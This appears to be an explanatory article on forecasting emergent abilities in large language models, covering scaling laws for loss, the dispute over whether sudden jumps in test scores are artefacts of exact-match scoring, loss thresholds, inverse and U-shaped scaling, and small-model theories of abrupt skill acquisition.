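# Predicting emergent AI capabilities before training, and the problem of limiting AI systems to fixed tasks

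## What it means for a capability to emerge, and to predict it

Predicting an AI model's capabilities before training means estimating, from smaller models or other evidence, what a larger model will be able to do. A capability is something a model can do to a stated standard when given a suitable input. For example, a model might add three-digit numbers correctly nine times in ten. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers are fairly good at forecasting such a model's average error at predicting text before they train it, but much worse at forecasting which particular tasks it will be able to do. This gap matters to anyone who has to judge whether a planned model will be safe, or who wants to restrict a finished one to a single job.

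### Training, loss and test scores

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Its developers start with random parameters and run huge quantities of text through the network. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This stage is called pretraining. The developers don't program grammar or arithmetic into the network. A user gives the model a task by phrasing it as text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of an unfinished sentence that begins "The Swahili translation of", which a capable model will complete with the translation.

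Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, measured on text that the developers held back from training. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A loss of 2 means that the right token typically got a probability of about 13.5 per cent, and a loss of 0 would mean that it always got 100 per cent. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. It is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction.

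A downstream score is a model's result on a task such as mathematics or coding. It depends partly on post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Developers may train the model on examples of instructions carried out well, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. A forecast based on pretraining alone will miss gains from post-training, and according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from this later stage.

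### The scaling law for loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates compute, model size or data to loss or to a test score. The standard one for loss comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their final losses with

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

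N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants.

- E is the loss that remains however large the model gets. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor would often be wrong about the next word.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a network of limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from having trained it for a limited number of steps on a limited amount of text.

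The constants need some care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the data points off a published chart, refitted the formula and got noticeably different values. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed, and rounding in the published version had made things worse. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Putting them into the formula for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and for an imaginary model with a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and a tenth of its data, gives this:

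| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary small model | 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.17 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took similar amounts of compute to train. Gopher is the larger network, but it was trained on too little text, so the data term raises its loss by more than its extra size lowers it. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out from their small models that Gopher's compute would be better used to train a network a quarter of the size on over four times the text. They then trained Chinchilla to test this, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

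Loss forecasts are less certain than the formula suggests. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, fitted this formula in the usual way, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run, the alternatives differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that spread arose because the usual fitting method didn't find the best fit. But on synthetic data, two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible still differed about 75-fold. This is a problem for anyone who needs to know how much compute a given loss requires. It matters less for predicting loss itself, because the curve is so flat: from the first row of the table to the last, compute rises a hundredfold and loss falls by 0.2.

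### Two meanings of emergence

A developer cannot tell from any of this whether the model will be able to add. The usual reference for that kind of question is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected results from several families of models and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability. Plotted against scale, the score for such an ability stays near zero or near guessing up to some threshold, then rises well above that level.

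The definition combines suddenness, the sharp bend in the chart, with unpredictability, the failure of extrapolation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in an explainer that the one-sentence version of the definition mentions neither, although readers generally consider both essential to the claim.

A capability can appear suddenly and still be predictable. Suppose a developer trains a model ladder, a series of models built by one recipe with increasing amounts of compute, and its four models can take in 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens of text at a time. A test gives each model a 6,000-token contract, followed by a question about a clause at the start. The first three models have to guess, because they can't take in the clause and the question together. The fourth can, and it answers correctly. The score jumps at the fourth model, and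 anyone who knew the four limits could have predicted that.

Suppose the same four models score 20, 25, 30 and 35 on a translation test. A straight line through those scores predicts 40 and 45 for the next two models, but they score 36 and 37. The forecast is wrong even though the scores never jump. Wei and colleagues allow for this when they warn that an ability may appear and then level off.

The contract example also shows that a capability is unpredictable only relative to a method. Forecasters could not have predicted the capability from the three smaller models' scores, but they could easily have predicted it from the limits on those models' input. In the sense most useful for forecasting, an emergent capability is therefore one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable *by extrapolation from the smaller ones*, even if another method could have predicted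 it. The definition by Wei and colleagues remains in common use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it and notes the dispute over whether the jumps are real or result from how researchers score the tests.

Scientists had long used the word "emergence" differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces it from the philosopher George Henry Lewes in 1877 through the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different." In the study of complex systems, emergence concerns how a system's parts relate to the whole. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of a fluid, whose flow an engineer can predict from bulk quantities such as pressure and mass without following individual molecules. Emergence in this sense means that a new, coarser description has become available that still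 predicts what the system will do. It need not involve abrupt change, and a bend in a chart of test scores isn't enough to establish it. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of new internal structure in the network before they use the word.

As CSET observes, every ability of a neural network is emergent in a looser version of the older sense, because developers design the training procedure and not the abilities. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) uses an intermediate sense, which Wei and colleagues adapted for their general definition. It applies "emergence" to any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and keeps "phase transition" for the sharp ones. That usage would have prevented a good deal of confusion if it had caught on.

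### A smooth average over uneven parts

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, argues that large models combine a predictable loss on a broad range of text with specific abilities that nobody can predict. It compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

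Suppose that one token in a million of the held-back text is the answer to an addition problem, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to almost 0 as a model grows. The model has gone from being unable to add to adding almost perfectly, but this lowers the average loss by only about 0.000005, which is too little to see on a loss curve. Because the average combines the losses on a vast number of tokens, we can infer very little from it about the loss on any one of them.

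The best-known example in the paper is addition. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent right and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues show two similar curves, for a test of general knowledge and for writing short programs. Anyone who predicted the larger models' performance by extending the flat part of these curves would have been badly wrong. But the three curves don't show that specific abilities are unpredictable by every method, so they don't establish the strong form of the thesis.

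### When, how strong, and what else

"Can we predict capabilities?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is when a known ability will appear. The test already exists, today's models score in the noise floor (the range at or near zero or chance, where models cannot be told apart), and the forecaster has to name the compute or the loss at which scores will leave it. Experts have got this wrong even when they already had the test. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or its training objective might be to blame. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, a model of the same broad design trained with about eight times the compute, then scored above chance. A forecast also has to specify the recipe, because a 62-billion-parameter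 PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where two older models more than twice its size had not. A successful forecast would state a range of compute for a given recipe before anyone trains the larger model, and scores would leave the noise floor within that range. The range has to be narrow, because a forecast spanning a thousandfold increase in compute would usually be correct but too vague to be useful.

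A forecast of how strong the ability will be should give a score with a margin of error, say 62 per cent give or take 4. It succeeds if the finished model's score falls within that margin and the forecast is closer to it than a simple straight-line extrapolation would have been. Researchers can check such forecasts in two ways. In a held-out test, they fit their method to small models and try it on larger existing models that they left out of the fit. In a pre-registered forecast, they publish the prediction before the training run has finished. A pre-registered forecast is stronger evidence, because nobody can adjust a method, even unknowingly, to suit a result that does not yet exist.

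Ganguli and colleagues point out that whole areas of a model's competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to supply an input that requires them. As a mild example, they note that language models became increasingly usable as simple recommendation systems as they grew, though few people had thought to try them in that role. Wei and colleagues likewise think nobody is likely to know the full range of tasks that existing models can be prompted to do, let alone future ones.

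Success at this kind of prediction is hard to define because there is no score to compare with a forecast. The nearest thing would be a list of abilities, written before training, that included every important ability later found in a long and varied search of the finished model. The search could refute the list by finding a single unlisted ability, but it could never fully confirm the list because, as CSET notes, tests can generally show that an ability is present but not that it is absent. Good predictions of timing and strength don't help much, because both start from an existing test.

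How much this last question matters depends on the kind of system. Developers build a fixed-purpose system for a single identifiable task or a short list of tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a cat. A general-purpose system can do many distinct tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a memo on the research by Ganguli and colleagues, describes the large language models of its day as general-purpose. A cat detector may fail in surprising ways, but it can only output yes or no, so a short list covers nearly everything it can do. No one has such a list for a language model that can take in and produce any text. The argument that emergence rules out scoping, which means limiting a system to a stated task by design, by training or by rule, starts from the lack of such a list.

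## Sudden jumps in test scores and the dispute over how they are measured

The sudden jump in GPT-3's addition scores was one of many that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022 and charted against training compute. A year later, three researchers at Stanford argued that such jumps came largely from how people had graded the answers. If they were right, a developer might have predicted the jumps by grading the same answers differently.

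### The published record

The table lists some cases. LaMDA is a Google model built for conversation. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including history and law, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that its designers chose because GPT-3 models tended to answer them falsely. The third column shows the first model to score clearly above the floor, and the fourth shows the next smaller model in the same family.

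| Test | Family | First model above the floor | Next model down | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with 2- and 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters, 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 6.7 billion, 1.2 × 10²² | 2 |
| The same | LaMDA | 68 billion, 1.2 × 10²³ | 29 billion, 2.3 × 10²² | 5 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 280 billion, 5.5 × 10²³ | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10²² | 43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion, 5.6 × 10²³ | 7.1 billion, 8.5 × 10²¹ | 66 |
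| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion, 5.5 × 10²³ | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10²² | 43 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10²³ | 9 |

The last column helps show whether a jump was sudden. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns 25 per cent, and the 7-billion-parameter Gopher and Chinchilla models scored about that. The largest models did far better, but DeepMind had trained none in between. The steep line on the chart therefore connects only two points, and gradual improvement over a 43-fold increase in compute would have produced the same points. The GPT-3 arithmetic result is better evidence of a sharp change, because compute only doubled.

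Many of the other cases come from BIG-bench, a collection of tests. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks. Berti and colleagues recount that the project proposed two indicators, "linearity" and "breakthroughness", to describe how scores changed with scale. Wei and colleagues instead sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks. On 67, they stayed near chance and then rose well above it, 25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. No model beat chance on 45 others, and the remaining 40 fit none of these patterns, often because a task had too few questions or its scores didn't correlate with scale.

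Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which kinds of task fell into which group. The first famous examples of jumps came from arithmetic, but a relatively small share of mathematical tasks showed them. The share was highest for tasks testing analogical reasoning, telling apart the senses of a word, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding.

Current models passed these tests long ago. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) treats it as given that frontier models score above 80 per cent on many question-answering benchmarks. The old charts still show what developers would have seen and missed if they had looked to their smaller models for signs of what larger ones could do.

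### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long and the test is scored by exact match, which gives one point if all ten tokens are right and zero otherwise. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of earning the point is p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens | Points expected on a 300-question test |
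|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 271 |

The model in the first row gets half its tokens right, but it has about a 75 per cent chance of scoring zero on a 300-question test. Telling it apart from a model that truly cannot do the task would take thousands of questions. With 10,000 questions, it would earn about ten points. If the researcher counts wrong tokens instead, the same models improve steadily, with the count in the third column falling from 5 to almost zero.

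This is the centre of the argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They start from a scaling law in which the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

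Here c and α are constants. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, that probability is p = exp(−loss). For an answer of k tokens,

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{k} = \exp(-k \times \text{loss}), \qquad \text{wrong tokens} \approx k(1-p)$$

Under the first formula, halving the loss changes the score to its square root. In the ten-token example, starting from p = 0.5, four halvings would raise the score from 0.001 to 0.03, 0.18, 0.42 and 0.65. Each step reduces the loss by the same proportion, but on a short test the score would appear to stay flat and then climb.

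Schaeffer and colleagues add that a jump looks sharper when the test has too few questions to measure low scores, and when researchers have trained too few large models to show how scores rise with scale, as with Gopher.

The explanation is slightly different for multiple-choice questions, where the answer may be a single token. A model usually gets one point if it gives the right option more probability than any other, and no points otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 49 to 51 per cent goes from no points to full points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the general point that if a test records only whether a model's continuous underlying score exceeds a threshold, the recorded result can change sharply while the underlying score changes smoothly across models. The average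 over a whole test jumps only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same model scale, and otherwise rises gradually.

The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Errors tend to cluster, and when they do, a model with p = 0.5 will get more than one answer in a thousand entirely right. Results on multi-step user-interface tasks in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) allow a rough check. One fine-tuned model got 64 to 71 per cent of individual steps right. If errors were independent, it would complete 11 to 18 per cent of five-step tasks and 7 to 13 per cent of six-step tasks. It actually completed 21.3 and 7.6 per cent. The formula underestimates success on the five-step tasks, but it explains why a model that usually gets each step right so rarely completes the whole task.

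### What the Stanford experiments tested

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked each to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and to add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above zero on exact match, and scores fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

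This is good evidence that the zeros were misleading, but weaker evidence that the models were steadily learning to add. Given 4,213 + 3,568, a model can improve its edit distance without learning to carry, just by learning that the answer has four digits and probably starts with a 7. The two largest models also differ 26-fold in size, so the smooth curve is based on as few data points as some of the jumps are.

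The team could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so it used published BIG-bench results to see which metrics produced jumps. Its emergence score divides the total rise in a model family's results by the typical step between neighbouring models. Results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give a score of 40/10 = 4, while results of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 40 give 40/1 = 40. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence by this measure. In a separate list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities appeared under exact match or the multiple-choice grade.

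The 92 per cent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the jumps would appear under a metric that most tasks use even if the metric had nothing to do with them. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-bench often scores one task with several metrics, and that the other metrics showed no jump. They also warn that some jumps will appear by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give roughly 90,000 combinations to search (the paper's own figure is a million).

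The researchers then deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, they trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. In another, networks learned to classify handwritten characters, and a jump appeared when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters right in a row. These experiments show that a metric alone can create a jump, but they can't show that it created any particular jump in a language model.

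Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that LaMDA's loss on the correct answers was improving at model sizes where the ordinary score was still flat. They still doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, partly because, in a separate check, three BIG-bench tasks that call for a written answer kept their jump under metrics that give partial credit. One such metric was BLEU, which compares short runs of words in the answer with those in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply, which is that BLEU can also make gradual improvement look sudden. It multiplies its component scores, so an answer that shares no run of four words with the reference gets zero overall, as does even a perfect three-word answer. But the loss curves of Wei and colleagues also bent visibly where the ordinary scores took off, and the choice of BLEU doesn't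 explain that.

Many of the claims made in public were stronger than the paper's. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." In its limitations section, the paper says it claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that large language models cannot have such abilities.

### When only the exact answer counts

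According to Quanta Magazine, Jason Wei responded that in a skill like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. A customer has no use for an invoice total with four of its five digits correct. The same applies to harmful uses, since an attacker gains little from a program that is 90 per cent correct but fails to break into the server.

This is surely right about the consequences. A model that goes from completing one task in a thousand to nine in ten has become much more useful, even if its token probabilities improved smoothly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes a related argument about long tasks. If every step must succeed and the model can't correct its own mistakes, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, the figure rises to about 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible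 task ten times longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) applies the same mathematics to the rising length of task that AI agents can complete. As the error rate approaches zero, that length grows without limit.

The reply concerns which metric matters and doesn't address the Stanford team's explanation of the shape of the curve. A different metric may still be better for forecasting. There is also reason to worry about scores of zero. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt would probably score zero on a safety test of 300 questions with one attempt at each. But someone who can easily check each attempt can keep trying, and 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

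### Thresholds in the loss

A more direct reply would be to find a jump that persists when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) claim to have found several in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted scores against pretraining loss because model size and compute had proved poor predictors of scores across models trained in different ways. For example, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model could beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute because it was trained on more text, with better filtering.

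Researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and gave the copies twelve tests. At a given loss, models of all three sizes scored about the same. On eight tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese examination called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Another 28 smaller models, each trained on no more than 500 billion tokens, scored close to the level of guessing on the same four tests.

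Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the probability the model assigned to the right option, showed the same bend. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task.

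A model can halve its Brier score without learning anything about which answer goes with which question. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts 100 per cent on option A has an average score of 1.5, while one that always puts 25 per cent on each option scores 0.75. In the runs by Du and colleagues, the score fell towards 0.75 but got no lower until loss reached the threshold. They think the same thing happened in the LaMDA results. They infer from the size of the published values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, on each of the four tasks, only the largest model did better than guessing.

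This is a serious problem for the strong form of the mirage argument. A smooth curve doesn't help a forecaster if it is smooth because it measures something other than the ability. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in LaMDA, where the model's loss on the right and wrong options at first fell together. Accuracy rose only at the scale where the two losses began to diverge.

The thresholds also have limits. Du and colleagues applied continuous measures only to the two multiple-choice examinations. The mathematics problems require an exact final answer after several steps of working, so the p¹⁰ explanation could still account for their flat start. Loss also depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens, so the same ability would appear at a loss other than 2.2 in another laboratory's models. Finally, the charts show a bend followed by a gradual climb,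 which is much less abrupt than an ability switching on.

Some studies of small models also report abrupt changes under continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that identical models trained from different random starting points still split into two groups. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds breaks in several continuous statistics during the training of a small model.

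### Scores that fall before they rise

The p¹⁰ account is also hard to reconcile with results showing that larger models do worse on some tasks. If p rises steadily with scale, then p¹⁰ must rise too, whether slowly or suddenly.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It drew more than eighty entries and gave awards to eleven, on which performance tended to fall as models grew to as many as 280 billion parameters. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on the eleven tasks. Its largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the competition. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it followed a U shape, falling and then recovering, and on one it improved throughout. A forecaster who had extended the earlier downward trends would have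 predicted the wrong direction for most of the tasks.

Their suggested explanation is that each task contains a second, easier task that a model can do instead of the intended one. In one of the eleven, the model must treat numbers as text and give the first digit of 998+109, which is 9. A small model can neither follow the instruction nor add the numbers, so it answers at random. A medium-sized model can add them, so it gets 1,107 and answers 1. A large enough model should follow the instruction and answer 9. PaLM kept getting worse on this task as it got larger, so the recovery is hypothetical there. The researchers call the explanation speculative because they ran no experiment to test it. They also caution that a U-shaped curve doesn't mean the largest model does well, because on several tasks the largest PaLM was no better than the smallest, or close to chance.

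Performance can also improve as models get larger and then worsen. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which reports the results of a competition, describes this pattern on a task in which models must resist instructions planted in the text they are processing.

A flat overall score can hide opposite changes on easy and hard questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in several tests by difficulty. As models scaled up, scores on hard questions fell and later recovered, while scores on easy questions rose, fell back, and then improved steadily. Suppose four successive models score 30, 40, 30 and 60 per cent on the easy half of a test, and 20, 10, 20 and 30 per cent on the hard half. Their overall scores are 25, 25, 25 and 45 per cent. A researcher looking only at the overall scores would see no change across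 the first three models and then a jump, even though the scores on both halves changed with each successive model.

A U-shaped curve does not necessarily disprove the Stanford argument. The prize tasks were mostly multiple choice, so the probability of the right answer could have risen smoothly while the probability of a tempting wrong answer rose faster. But the smooth measure would then have risen while accuracy fell, which is worse for a forecaster than having no smooth measure. The pattern found by Wu and Lo is more encouraging, because it suggests that separating easy questions from hard ones may reveal a change before the overall score moves. They propose a forecasting method based on this.

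### Whether anyone could have forecast the jumps

Participants in this dispute have conflated the claim that a jump is partly an artefact of marking with the claim that somebody could have forecast it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the mirage argument as inferring the second claim from the first. If an ability is called emergent because it is unpredictable, and a continuous metric makes it more predictable, then the emergence was a mirage. The argument is valid, but its second premise needs evidence that Schaeffer and colleagues didn't collect. They predicted how changing the metric, test size or answer length would alter the scores of existing models. They didn't fit a curve to the small models and use it to predict the large one, either as a held-out test or as a pre-registered forecast.

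In 2022, Wei and colleagues saw LaMDA's loss improve smoothly while its test scores stayed flat, but they reported that the loss didn't enable them to predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection to the Stanford paper in Quanta Magazine. She said that it doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* lists the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models first among the reasons for finding emergence notable.

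A good forecast of p can still give a poor forecast of the score. Suppose a developer expects a planned model to get 95 per cent of tokens right, and it gets 97 per cent. On ten-token answers, the forecast score is 60 per cent and the actual score is 74 per cent, which is a tolerable error. On hundred-token answers, the forecast is 0.6 per cent and the actual score is 4.8 per cent, eight times as high. If errors are not independent, the developer also has to forecast how they cluster.

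A jump in scores that is not a measurement artefact may be easier to forecast. Once a developer has seen MMLU scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2, the threshold Du and colleagues describe, it can use the scaling law for loss to estimate when any later model with the same training text and design will reach that loss. The developer may not even need a large model to find the threshold. The 1.5-billion-parameter run used about an eighteenth of the compute of the 32-billion-parameter run, and its scores started to rise at about the same loss. But before any model has crossed a threshold, the same theory provides no evidence that the threshold exists. Du and colleagues note that further thresholds at larger scales are possible but not guaranteed.

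Both sides offer practical advice for developers who want warning of a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend forecasting with continuous or linear metrics, or using a very large number of test questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* also suggests separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, and looking inside the network for signs of progress that come before the visible jump. Work by Du and colleagues suggests comparing any smooth measure with what a model would score with no knowledge of the questions.

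## Theory and small-model experiments on why abilities appear abruptly

A developer who understood why an ability appears at a particular scale might be able to calculate the threshold before any model had crossed it. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms and studied most of them by training small networks on artificial tasks whose rules they wrote themselves. In one such setting, they correctly predicted how a threshold would move when the data changed. Predicting the threshold for a specific ability in a large language model is harder.

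### A smooth curve made of small steps

Ganguli and colleagues had observed that a smooth average loss can hide abrupt changes in particular abilities. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical model. They suppose that a language model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, or quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not learned. One quantum might be a fact, and another might be the rule for continuing a numbered list. Training picks up the most useful quanta first, so a larger model has the same ones as a smaller model plus some rarer ones. They also assume that usefulness declines as a power law. If we rank the quanta from most to least used, the fraction of tokens that the k-th one helps to predict is

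$$p_k \propto \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}}$$

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that each token depends on just one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on the token from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

$$\text{loss}(n) = a\sum_{k\le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{c}{n^{\alpha}}$$

where c is another constant, and the last step replaces the sum with an integral. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the final term has the same form as the size term in the scaling law for loss. Each new quantum lowers the loss by a tiny step, and there are so many steps that the curve looks smooth. With α = 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues measured on real language models, a model must learn ten times as many quanta to reduce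 that final term by 17 per cent.

They first tried the idea on a task built to satisfy their assumptions. A network receives a string of 100 ones and zeros and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three positions in the string, and the network must determine whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. Some subtasks come up far more often than others, following a power law. As they increased the network's size or its training data, the average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drop tended to come earlier for common subtasks than for rare ones.

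The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for openly available Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They explain the gradual cases by supposing that those tokens depend on many quanta. This may be right, but the theory then fits both abrupt and gradual curves, so neither is strong evidence for it. They concede that it might be simpler to treat the whole process as smooth.

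They also tried to measure the frequencies of the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped together those that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, where the theory implied −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The shape of the loss curve can't show whether the theory is right either, because other theories also produce power laws. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives one from an assumption about the barriers that training must cross to reach each new skill.

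If the quantization model is right, a skill's threshold depends on how often the skill is useful. Suppose one skill appears in models with 1 billion parameters, and another helps with a tenth as many tokens. The rarer skill should need ten times as much training text and a network about 8.4 times as large. Michaud and colleagues suggest this kind of forecast as a possibility. It would be difficult in practice, because the forecaster would have to estimate, before any model had the skill, how often it would improve predictions. For long division, counting the worked examples in the training text would give only a rough estimate. The calculation also assumes that all skills take up equal space in the network and that no skill depends on another, but long division depends on subtraction.

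### Abilities that need several skills at once

When a task needs several skills, a model that lacks any one of them will fail. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) using a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a large or small circle or triangle in red or blue. They trained the model on only some of the eight combinations and asked it for the others. After about 20 passes through the training data, it could produce unseen blue combinations that differed from a training image in one attribute. Small blue triangles, which differed from every training image in two attributes, appeared quite suddenly after about 40 passes.

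Progress looked smooth when the researchers scored shape, size and colour separately and averaged the results. But when they multiplied the three scores, so that a picture had to be right in every respect, the combined score stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. This is the same arithmetic as for the ten-token answer, with skills in place of tokens. The separate scores also explain when the jump came. The model had learned shape and size well before it could reliably change the colour, and the combined ability required all three.

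Okawa and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If a model has a chance p of picking up each missing skill at each training step, independently of the others, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all n skills after t steps is

$$\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With p at 1 per cent, the number of steps needed to reach a given probability is as follows.

| Skills needed | 10 per cent chance of having them all | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
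|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 steps | 69 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 |

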